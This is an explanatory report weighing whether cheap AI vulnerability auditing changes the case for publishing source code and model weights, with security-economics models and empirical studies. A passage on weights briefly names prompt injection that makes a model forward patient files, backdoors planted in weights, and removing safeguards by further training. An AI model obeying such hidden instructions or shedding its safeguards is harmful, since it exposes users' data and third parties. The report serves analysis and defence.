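# Does machine code auditing change whether it is safe to publish source code and model weights?

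## What is released when code or a model is published, and who can be harmed?

In April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the source code of its main product. In May NHS England, which runs England's health service, made its code private by default. Both did so because AI systems can now search public code for security flaws. But in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), the UK's Government Digital Service told public bodies to keep publishing, arguing that openness does not create the flaws and that attackers can find them in other ways.

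The argument is older than AI code auditing. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, from the early 2000s, described both camps. Supporters of open source expected users and experts to study public code and find its flaws, while opponents expected hackers to study it too. Pumfleet (2026), writing for Cal.com in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared open code to "the blueprints to the vault". How well that comparison holds depends a lot on what an attacker could learn without the source code.

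### Source code, binaries and hosted services

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Open-source projects publish that text and let anyone reuse it, while closed-source vendors withhold it. Programmers normally keep the code in a repository, which also holds the history of every change and often notes and settings, so publishing a repository reveals somewhat more than the program. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), NHS England's internal guidance listed architectural decisions and configuration detail among the things that public repositories might expose.

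In an invented example, clinics use a program to send letters to patients. Each letter has a number, which a patient's browser uses to request it. The program checks that the person asking has logged in, but a programmer forgot to make it check that the letter belongs to that person. Any patient can therefore read everybody's letters by changing the number in the request.

Someone with the source code can find this by reading it. The function that fetches letters lacks a line that the function for fetching test results has, and the difference is easy to see when the two are compared. They can also run a private copy and try the trick on it without anyone at the clinic knowing.

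Suppose instead that the vendor sells only the binary, the compiled form that a computer runs. Compiling usually removes the programmer's comments and many of the names, and tools called decompilers can rebuild only part of the readable code. The binary still lacks the check, just as the source does. The outsider has to work harder to see which function does what, but can still analyze the program in private for as long as they like.

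In a hosted service, the program runs only on its owner's servers, and outsiders have neither the source code nor the binary. They see only the login page and whatever the server sends back. An outsider could still find this particular flaw by opening two accounts and using one to request the other's letter. But those requests go through the owner's servers, so the owner can log, slow or block them.

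According to the Government Digital Service, attackers without source code can still probe running services, feed them unusual inputs, and analyse binaries and dependencies. Dependencies are the ready-made components inside a program, and many are open source, so an outsider can often read parts of a "closed" program in full. The Digital Service conceded that publication helps attackers "modestly", by reducing their uncertainty and speeding up their analysis, and that AI may enlarge the effect. It gave no measurement of the effect, and much of the dispute is about its size.

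Cal.com handles its customers' data on its own servers, so if it closes the source, a newcomer can only interact with the running service and can't read its code, unless somebody kept a copy.

### The life of a vulnerability

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break a program's security. Suppose it entered the clinic program in 2021. It is a zero-day until the maintainers, the people responsible for fixing and releasing the software, learn about it, whether or not anyone else knows.

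On 1 March 2026 a researcher notices the vulnerability. To confirm it, she writes a short script that requests every letter number in turn and saves the responses. The script is an exploit, a working program or input that uses the vulnerability. A criminal could run the same script as an attack. She reports the flaw privately, and the maintainers ask her to keep quiet until they have a fix, an arrangement security researchers call an embargo.

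On 9 March a maintainer adds the missing line. If the project is open source, the change may appear that day in the public repository, where anyone can read it and work out what it fixes. The new version comes out on 20 March. One careful clinic installs it on 21 March, many others install it in June, and a few never do.

From 9 March the flaw is an N-day, a flaw that the maintainers have disclosed or fixed but that remains on systems without the fix. In the week before, when the maintainers knew about it and the public did not, neither label fits well. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it. It is 12 days for the careful clinic and about three months for the clinics that install the fix in June.

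The gap between a fix becoming visible to attackers and users having it depends on how the vendor distributes the software. A closed-source vendor's fix becomes visible when the new binary ships, because an attacker can compare it with the old one to see what changed. The owner of a hosted service repairs its own servers, which gives every user the fix at once, so there is almost no gap.

In open-source projects, the public can see a fix before it can install it as a release, as happened for the 11 days between 9 and 20 March. Sometimes the wait is much longer. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that reached a project's main code but never reached a released version. Nisimi calls these "backport gaps", and Bressers says finding them was once very hard and is now very easy. The embargo is also under strain. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting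 Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves maintainers less time to patch and release.

An attacker may not need to discover a new vulnerability. When Anderson wrote, most network exploits used published vulnerabilities for which patches already existed. Updates can break critical systems, and he cited research showing that many customers may be rational to wait to install them.

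### Machine auditing

Machine auditing uses automated tools to search for security flaws. The simplest tools, fixed-rule scanners, compare code with a list of bad patterns, such as a password left in a file or a component with a published flaw. Fuzzing tools run the program on random inputs, often millions of them, and watch for crashes. AI agents, the newest kind, read the code, identify a possible flaw, run the program to test for it, and write a report.

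The first two would probably miss the clinic flaw. The code contains no forbidden pattern, because the flaw is a missing line. The program also doesn't crash; it returns a valid letter to the wrong person. Finding the flaw requires some understanding of what the program is for, which an AI agent can often get from the code and its comments.

Fuzzing misses even some bugs that cause crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years. The flaw appears only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 slices. Ordinary video has a handful per frame, and random inputs are very unlikely to produce that many. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching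 the problem. The flaw was not severe, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

They also explain that their examples are mostly memory errors of this sort, in which a program reads or writes where it should not, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically. No equally simple check would confirm the clinic flaw, because somebody has to know who is supposed to read which letter. Evidence about memory errors may therefore slightly overstate AI agents' ability when applied to every kind of flaw.

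Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In six months of scanning important software, the company collected over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which its staff had managed to review about 6,000.

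### Kerckhoffs's principle and "many eyes"

Two old ideas appear in nearly every defence of open code, and people tend to read more into them than their authors claimed.

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article that set six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form: the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system".

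*Security Through Obscurity*, from Purdue University's information security centre, CERIAS, calls a cipher that relies on a hidden algorithm "brittle", because once an enemy learns the algorithm, the cipher gives little or no protection and nobody can repair it. Anderson gives the real example of the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was fairly obscure, and for years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

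Kerckhoffs told designers to build as if the enemy already had the design, which a closed-source vendor can do without publishing anything. His principle also assumes a secret that its owners chose and can change. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget his third requirement, that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. The clinic can replace a stolen password in a minute, but a vulnerability such as a missing check is a secret nobody chose, and it remains until somebody has noticed it, fixed it and shipped the fix. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason to keep passwords out of all repositories, public or private, which is also the Government Digital Service's rule, but it does not settle whether patients are safer if strangers can read the code before anyone has found the vulnerability.

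The other idea comes from *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of Eric Raymond's 1990s essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His more careful version is that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He thought this works because each user strains the program in a different way and brings different tools to the problem. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, added that the person who finds a bug is usually not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

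Raymond was writing about bugs in general, the kind that users run into and complain about. A patient who only opens her own letters will never run into the clinic flaw. He also assumed that many people would read the code, "a thousand eager co-developers" in his words, but a public repository that nobody reads gets no benefit from being public. Finally, he assumed that people who find bugs will report them, which an attacker won't do. Machine auditing bears most directly on the second assumption, since a small project with no readers can now have an AI agent read all of its code, and an attacker can use one to do the same. Anthropic's backlog of some 23,000 unreviewed candidates suggests that finding bugs may no longer be the harder job, as Torvalds said it was.

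### Weights, training code and training data

An AI model has different parts from an ordinary program. Its developers collect training data, such as text or images, and run training code that prepares the data and trains the model. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. A fairly ordinary program then loads the weights and computes answers from them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

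Developers can publish any of these parts without the others. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI released weights, training code and data together for its OLMo models. The research collective EleutherAI published the Pile, a large dataset of training text, separately, and Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT is training code that people can run on their own text. People use the phrase "open-source AI" for several of these kinds of release, so the phrase alone doesn't identify which parts are public. A company may also publish none of the parts and offer the model only as a hosted service.

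Weights resemble a binary in that anyone who has them can run the model privately and test it without limit, but nobody wrote the numbers by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. A holder can still change the model's behaviour by training it further on new examples, without understanding what any single number does.

### Flaws and misuse

The word "security" covers two different risks here, and they fall on different people.

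One is the risk from a flaw. Suppose the clinic downloads an open-weights model to sort its email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the model follows them and forwards patient files. Or someone tampered with the weights before the clinic downloaded them and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The program that loads the weights can also have ordinary vulnerabilities. In all these cases the harm falls on the model's users and the people whose data they hold, as it did with the letters. Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, reports security professionals describing a race to find and patch such flaws.

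The other risk is misuse, which can happen even when a model works exactly as its developers built it. Someone could download a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities and use it to attack a clinic that has never used or heard of the model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious class of vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the weights, and at first gave access only to a limited group of partners and open-source developers.

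The clinic wants the flaw in its software repaired and will install the fix sooner or later, but a person misusing a model doesn't want a safer version and can keep the old copy. The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards, meaning training or filters that stop it from helping with harmful tasks, and can close an abuser's account. Once the model is published, the developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded or cut off access to them, and those people can try to train the existing safeguards away.

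The two overlap somewhat. A trick that gets a model past its safeguards exploits a defect in the model, but the victims may be third parties. Ordinary source code can also endanger third parties if the program is a tool for breaking into computers. Most programs, including the clinic's letter program, don't give anyone a new way to attack other people's computers.

For both risks, the relevant harm is the marginal risk, meaning what publication adds to what people could already do. The Government Digital Service similarly asks a department that wants to close its code for a short statement of who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would realistically follow. For the letter program, the marginal risk is how much sooner an attacker would find the missing check by reading the code than by trying numbers from two accounts. For a model, it is what someone could do with the downloaded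 weights that they couldn't do with hosted models or weights already in circulation.

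## In theory, does openness help attackers or defenders more?

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved that, under the usual assumptions of software reliability theory, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Publishing the source code helps both sides find flaws faster, by the same factor. Anderson added that real programs depart from those assumptions in ways that can favour either side.

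Some readers took Anderson to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. In his fuller paper, he answered by comparing his theorem to one from auction theory. Economists can prove that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount on average. In practice, small differences in the rules for selling radio spectrum had a huge effect on what governments earned. The auction theorem is useful because designers can use it to identify which conditions to check, and Anderson wanted his own theorem to serve the same purpose for software.

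### The proof

Suppose a large program starts with N₀ flaws. A test is any attempt to find a flaw, such as trying an odd input, reading the code for an hour or running an AI agent once. Each flaw has a rate ε, the chance that one random test finds it. An obvious flaw might have a rate of 1 in 100 and an obscure one 1 in 1,000,000.

Testers run t tests and remove each flaw as soon as they find it. A flaw with rate ε survives all t tests with probability e^(−εt). For the next test to find it, the flaw must have survived and the test must hit it, which has probability ε·e^(−εt). Adding this up over all the flaws gives the chance E that the next test finds something (a test that hits two flaws counts twice):

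E(t) = Σ ε·e^(−εt)

An attacker is a tester who doesn't report what he finds, so E is also the attacker's chance of success on his next test.

Anderson's appendix shows that E can't stay high for long. Let N be the number of flaws left. Each test removes E flaws on average, so dN/dt = −E. Now define S = N + E·t. (The argument comes from statistical mechanics, where S would be an entropy and 1/t a temperature.) Differentiating S gives

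dS/dt = −E + E + t·dE/dt = t·dE/dt

E falls as testers remove flaws, so S falls too. S starts at N₀ and N is never negative, so E·t is at most N₀, and E is at most N₀/t.

He then argues that E·t is roughly constant over a wide range. It is zero before testing starts, and it returns to zero once testers have tried every input the program can take. In between it reaches some maximum, K. Call the shortfall from that maximum g, so that E·t = K − g. Since g always lies between 0 and K, it can't grow like a power of t. If it shrinks like A/t, it accounts for less than one flaw after A tests, so Anderson ignores it. If it changes very slowly, he treats it as part of the constant. That leaves

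E(t) ≈ K/t

For this to hold, the flaws must be spread over the rates with density K/ε, which means that every tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same number of flaws, roughly 2.3K. Substituting that density into the sum gives ∫ ε·(K/ε)·e^(−εt) dε, which is K/t. After 10,000 tests, nearly all the danger comes from flaws that take around 10,000 tests to find, because the flaws that take 100 tests are gone and the ones that take a hundred million almost never turn up. If K is 10, the next test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, and halving that chance takes another 10,000 tests.

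The upper limit, N₀/t, holds for any collection of independent flaws. The approximation K/t is less reliable and is probably best treated as a rough rule, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard-to-find flaws. If every flaw were equally hard to find, E would fall exponentially instead. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) cites a comparison by Alhazmi and Malaiya in which Anderson's model fitted data from real systems worse than competing models did.

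### Why the source code cancels out

Suppose that searching without the source code is λ times harder, so that the rate at which testing finds a given flaw drops from ε to ε/λ. If the defenders have run t tests with the source, an attacker without it has a K/(λt) chance of finding a flaw on each test, which is λ times lower than with it.

But if the defenders also lacked the source, their t tests were only as effective as t/λ tests with it. More bugs therefore remain, and a test with the source would succeed with probability K/(t/λ), or λK/t. Without the source, the attacker's test is λ times less effective, so his chance of success is again K/t.

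With K = 10 and λ = 4, the defenders' 10,000 past tests without the source are equivalent to only 2,500 tests with it. Someone with the source would then succeed once in 250 tests. The attacker also lacks the source, so he succeeds once in 1,000 tests, the same rate as if everyone had always had it.

A vendor's own staff can test with the source, but Anderson argued that this makes little difference for a large commercial product. Dozens of staff might test it for months, and then tens of thousands of outside beta testers try it without the source. Even if bugs were 100 times harder to find without the source (λ = 100), he wrote, the outsiders' effort would soon far exceed the insiders'. He cited an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. Nearly all the testing that matters is therefore done without the source, just as the attacker's is.

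The result holds only if there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, the flaws are independent of each other, testers find them at random, and maintainers fix them immediately without adding new ones. Anderson and Moore later concluded in *Information Security Economics* that the choice between open and closed code may be an empirical question that depends on how closely a real system follows this model.

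### Where the symmetry breaks

Fixes take time. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed operating-system bugs the eighth time customers reported them. When his team gave one vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed, so tests count towards t only once users have installed the resulting fixes.

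Delays can also make openness matter temporarily, even if it makes no difference in the long run. In Anderson's example, a researcher publishes a new type of attack. An attacker can browse the Linux source to see whether the attack applies there, but has to build test cases and tools to find out whether it works on Windows. Linux's defenders can look just as quickly, so the outcome depends on who looks first and how long the repair takes.

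Openness can also create more repair work at the start. Anderson pointed out that beta testers with the source code would find bugs more efficiently. The product would soon be as reliable as before, but the vendor's staff would have had to fix many more bugs. He thought avoiding this extra work might sometimes be a good reason to keep the source closed. That reason is stronger for a small volunteer team that has just received several hundred AI-written bug reports.

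Flaws often come in families. When Anderson wrote, most reported flaws in operating systems were stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a fixed space in memory. This similarity probably helped attackers at first, because they could build one tool to bombard many programs with unsuitable inputs. It later helped defenders, because compilers and programmer training could deal with the whole family at once.

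Testers differ in motivation too. Evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than outsiders who want to break the system. In the early 1990s, Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. But programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, in which case openness would lower K itself.

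Finally, an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the one the attacker found is about 1 in 1,000. About 999,000 flaws remain, so the next attacker still needs only about 1,000 hours.

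This example doesn't obey the K/t rule, because all its flaws are equally hard to find. Hiding the source clearly helps the defender here. With λ = 4, the attacker needs 4,000 hours instead of 1,000, and the defender loses little by giving up outsiders' help, since their work would barely have reduced the number of flaws. Eric Rescorla's 2004 data concern how fast searching uses up a program's flaws, a rate that matters a great deal for the whole argument.

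### When insiders do much of the testing

Anderson's cancellation relies on outsiders doing nearly all the work. The following extension, which drops that condition, is this report's own and not his.

Suppose insiders run *a* tests with the source, whether or not they publish it. Friendly outsiders, meaning those who report what they find, run *b* tests without the source if the code is closed, or *c* tests with it if the code is open.

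Against closed code, the defenders' effort is worth a + b/λ full tests, and the attacker's own test is λ times weaker than a full one. His chance per test is K divided by λ(a + b/λ), which is

K/(λa + b)

Against open code everyone's tests count in full, and his chance is

K/(a + c)

Closed code is safer if λa + b is larger than a + c, or

(λ − 1)a > c − b

The left side is the insiders' advantage over an attacker who can't see the source, and the right side is the outside help the vendor gives up by closing the code.

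Suppose insiders run 100 tests, and friendly outsiders would run 200 on open code but none on closed code (b = 0). If λ = 4, the attacker's chance per test is K/400 against closed code and K/300 against open code, so closing is somewhat safer. If λ = 1.5, the chance against closed code is K/150 and the chance against open code is still K/300, so closing doubles the attacker's chance. The two choices are equally safe at λ = 3.

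Anderson's result follows if, for example, a vendor has 50 inside testers and 20,000 outside ones, and the outsiders work equally hard with or without the source. At λ = 4, the closed total (λa + b) is 20,200 and the open total (a + c) is 20,050. These differ by less than 1%, so the insiders have little effect on the comparison.

If the vendor runs AI agents on its own source until they do as much testing as 20,000 testers, the closed total rises to 100,000 and the open total to only 40,000. An attacker's chance per test is then 2.5 times as high against the open code. Insiders now do most of the testing of the closed code, using source that the attacker lacks.

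Outsiders can run agents too, which raises c. But at λ = 4, openness is safer only if they add more than three tests for every one the insiders run. If they run only as many tests as the insiders, and would run none on closed code, openness is safer only when λ is below 2. λ may also fall, since an AI system that reads source well may also be good at analyzing binaries. If λ falls to 1, the source gives the insiders no advantage, and any extra outside help makes openness safer.

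The answer can therefore differ between two owners with the same software. The value of a is high for a company with a large auditing budget, but it may be close to zero for a volunteer project, which then depends on outsiders to audit its code. If no outsiders do, c is also zero, and publishing only makes the attacker's search easier. The inequality also assumes that K is the same whether or not the owner publishes. If openness makes programmers more careful, it helps defenders more than the inequality implies.

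Härtig and colleagues reached a similar rule with a different model. They objected that in Anderson's model the searchers passively observe bugs that appear at random, so they modelled a race instead. The defenders always have the source code. In each round, every attacker and every defender has one chance to find a particular flaw, and whichever side finds it first wins. Attackers win ties because they need only a crude exploit, while defenders must test and distribute a fix.

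Their example is a program of a million lines with 15 security flaws and 500 attackers. They calculated how many defenders it would take to have a 60% chance of finding all 15 flaws first, if each defender has a 0.001% chance per round of finding a given flaw and having the source makes the search five times easier. It would take 2,931 defenders if only they have the source, and 15,630 if the attackers have it too. Opening the code therefore helps defenders only if it multiplies their number by more than five. The inequality above gives nearly the same rule when b = 0, because the total number of tests with source must grow by more than a factor of λ.

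Härtig and colleagues concluded that obscurity can be an effective deterrent, and that attackers keep some chance of winning no matter how many defenders there are. The second claim follows from their model counting ties as wins for the attackers. If each round were half as long, ties would be rarer and the attackers' minimum chance of winning would shrink, so that minimum depends on how long their head start actually is. The model also leaves out friendly outsiders who test without the source code, and they were most of Anderson's testers.

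### When auditing becomes cheaper for everyone

Cheap auditing is available to attackers as well, and in the ideal model that needn't change anything. Suppose attackers run m tests with the source on a program that has already had t. Their first test succeeds with probability K/t, and after s tests of their own their chance of finding another new flaw is K/(t + s). Adding these up gives the expected number of flaws they find:

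K·ln(1 + m/t)

The number of flaws attackers find depends only on the ratio m/t. If AI lets both sides run a thousand times as many tests, m and t both grow a thousandfold and that number stays the same.

This assumes that the defenders finish, and users install the fixes, before the attackers begin. When a more capable AI model comes out, either side may test the code first. Suppose a program has had 100 tests with source so far, and a new model lets each side run 1,000 more. The table gives the number of flaws the attackers would expect to find if K = 10 and λ = 4, ignoring friendly outsiders.

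| | Open code | Closed code |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers search first | 24.0 | 12.5 |
| Defenders search and fix first | 6.5 | 2.0 |

Closing the code roughly halves the damage when attackers go first. But open code still suffers less damage when defenders go first (6.5) than closed code does when defenders are late (12.5). In this example, λ would have to be 11 for secrecy to help as much as going first. A closed-source vendor can also use the extra time that secrecy provides to run its own audit, and if it doesn't, it is relying on λ alone.

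In Anderson's model there is always another band of flaws that are ten times harder to find. Programs are finite, though, and with enough searching the flaws should start to run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a model around that possibility. A program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, the defender independently finds D, and nobody adds new ones. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws that he found and the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is

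A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number of them. If each finds 10, the attacker expects 9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found different ones. The expected number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this to two features of security: attackers can use any flaw that defenders have missed, and a fixed system has a finite number of flaws.

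Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate on a gap when the defending army is too small to cover its whole border, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. They applied the idea to automated vulnerability discovery, treating better tools as extra effort on both sides. They found the short-run effect ambiguous, because more searching might help attackers at first, but the flaws found by different automated tools may also overlap more than those found by different people, which favours defenders. If attacker and defender run the same AI model on the same code, the defender may already have fixed many of the flaws the attacker finds. In the long run, they expected defenders to benefit decisively if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

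Their paper doesn't cover a vendor publishing its source, but its formula can be applied to that case. Suppose outsiders do all the searching, and publication multiplies the number of flaws each side finds by λ = 4. If each side would have found 10 of the 100 flaws without the source, each now finds 40, and the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 9 to 24. If each would have found 22, each now finds 88, and the attacker's expected zero-days fall from about 17 to about 11. Publication reduces the attacker's expected zero-days when each side could find more than a fifth of the flaws without the source, or in general more than 1/(1 + λ) of them. On this model, a program that people have barely searched is a poor candidate for publication unless its owner audits it first.

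Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their analysis covers only a single round. They suspected that several rounds would not usually change the pattern but had not explored it in depth. In a real program, the attacker can use his 24 zero-days during the months before the defenders catch up, and a large eventual advantage for defence doesn't undo that harm.

### What attackers learn from each attempt

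These models all treat λ as given. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, tried to explain when secrecy works. His first example is a pit covered by leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but if he survives, or his friends see him fall, everyone else will walk round it. Secrecy is therefore most useful against a first attack, and loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned.

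Packaged software meets none of these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways to break in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy would take a serious risk by trying any of them. A hacker with many copies can try one after another, while others around the world do the same and post the results. Swire compares these hackers to video game players, who publish complete instructions for beating a game almost as soon as it comes out. A notice telling millions of users how to fix a flaw will also reach attackers.

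The same conditions apply to looking for flaws, although the analogy with pits isn't perfect, since a defender digs a pit on purpose and nobody chose the clinic's missing check. An attacker with a binary keeps everything he learns from each attempt, while the owner of a hosted service can block him and change the system before he returns. That makes each attack on a hosted service a little more like a first attack, so λ should be higher for hosted services than for downloadable software. Cheap agents weaken this protection if they can disguise their probes or learn enough from a few of them.

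In 2004 Swire turned the idea into a general model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The model rates how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Supporters of open source assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, while military planners assume the reverse. Swire used the term "information sharing" for cases where disclosure helps both a lot, and "public domain" for cases where it helps neither much. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical", since it uses ratings of high and low instead of numbers. That makes it less useful for close cases, where the answer depends on the size of λ or c.

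Swire looked more closely than Anderson at who the defenders are. The open-source argument depends on disclosure spreading good defences to others who need them. This matters most when a program has many independent users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them all to install a fix. An army can send a secret warning to its own bases and expect them to act on it. Cal.com can do something similar on its own servers, but FFmpeg's maintainers can't privately warn all their users, because anyone may have built a copy into another product without telling them.

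## What did the data show before machine auditing became cheap?

Before AI agents could audit code cheaply, researchers compared the security of open and closed software several times and found no large, consistent difference. They also disagreed about whether fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. These studies cover flaws that people found by hand or with older tools, so they are a poor guide to what agents will find. They do give rough estimates of quantities the theory left open, such as how quickly flaws run out and how often two searchers find the same one.

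### Do fixes use up the flaws?

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the whole effort of finding and publishing flaws did any good. A published fix lets attackers exploit the flaw during the patch gap. If nobody else would ever have found that flaw, keeping quiet would have prevented those attacks. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

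p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, C_pub is the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv is the damage an attacker would do in secret before anyone else noticed. If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, disclosure reduces expected damage only when p is above two-thirds. Rescorla chose to treat everyone who might rediscover the flaw as an attacker because that assumption favours disclosure.

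If a program has a vast number of flaws and years of searching barely reduce them, p must be small. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that discovery slows as a program ages. He used ICAT, the US government's index of published vulnerabilities, and kept 1,678 entries for programs with at least 20 flaws each. He then looked closely at two closed-source program versions, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open-source ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

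That is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The estimated trend was downward for three of the four programs, but the samples were small (39 flaws for FreeBSD) and the errors were large, so a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected. ICAT also didn't record when a flaw entered the code. Rescorla had to infer this from the earliest version listed as affected, and people who reported flaws often checked only recent versions. He pointed out that this makes flaws look younger than they are, which should exaggerate a decline rather than hide it.

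In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to date vulnerabilities more accurately. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and whose complete history of changes was public. For each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched old versions of the source by hand to find the one where the flaw first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines of code in the last version, 7.5 years later, were also in that first version.

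Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven statistical models to the times between reports, and one, Musa's logarithmic model, passed their tests. Using it, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws and that the rate of new reports had dropped from one every 20 days to one every 42. In this model, the rate of discovery eventually becomes inversely proportional to time, as in Anderson's K/t.

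The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people reported had lasted more than 2.6 years after the first version's release, and the true median must be longer because the data exclude flaws that nobody had found yet. The decline may be somewhat overstated. Outside projects often fixed several flaws in one bundle without giving details, and Ozment and Schechter had to count each bundle as one flaw. More importantly, nobody recorded how many people were searching or how hard. If interest in the old code faded, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained.

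The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Anderson read Rescorla's data as consistent with his own model, which predicts very slow improvement, and OpenBSD did improve slowly. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. But both are well-maintained projects that attract a lot of attention. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* covers a broader set of projects and reports no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs, though some individual projects had strong trends up or down. Together, these results probably mean that fixes deplete the existing flaws over years where somebody keeps looking, and that new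 code adds more.

### Open and closed products

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) made the broadest direct comparison of this period. Schryen chose 17 widely used packages, eight open source and nine closed, and matched them by function as far as he could. He collected the vulnerabilities published for each package up to January 2009, then searched vendors' sites and other databases by hand to see which had patches. Four of his pairs show how uneven the results were.

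| | Open-source product | Closed-source product |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2: 167 flaws, 20% unpatched | Internet Explorer 7: 74 flaws, 66% unpatched |
| Email | Thunderbird 1: 110 flaws, 5% unpatched | Outlook Express 6: 23 flaws, 65% unpatched |
| Web server | Apache 2: 80 flaws, 26% unpatched | IIS 5: 83 flaws, 48% unpatched |
| Office software | OpenOffice 2: 19 flaws, 21% unpatched | Office 2003: 99 flaws, 4% unpatched |

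The median share of flaws without a patch was 17.6% for open-source packages and 30.4% for closed ones. This comparison depends heavily on Microsoft, which made six of the nine closed packages. Microsoft also patched selectively. In Internet Explorer, the median severity on Schryen's ten-point scale was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones. Apple had left only 7% of the flaws in its closed operating system unpatched. Schryen concluded that patching depended mainly on the vendor's policy, though open-source development did seem to prevent "extremely bad" patching.

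He found no significant difference in how severe the flaws were, either. The typical open package had a median severity of 5.7, and the typical closed one 6.8 (p = 0.11). The share of flaws that were highly severe was 30% for open packages and 46% for closed ones (p = 0.06). But a sample of 17 packages can reliably reveal only a large difference, so Schryen's data don't show that open and closed software are equally secure.

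In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how fast vendors release patches, using records from the SecurityFocus database and CERT, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws. Open-source vendors released patches more quickly than closed-source ones. Publishing a flaw also made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is decent evidence for one of the advantages that supporters of open source claim. But it covers only the vendor's part of the delay, not how long users took to install the patch or how long the flaw had gone unnoticed.

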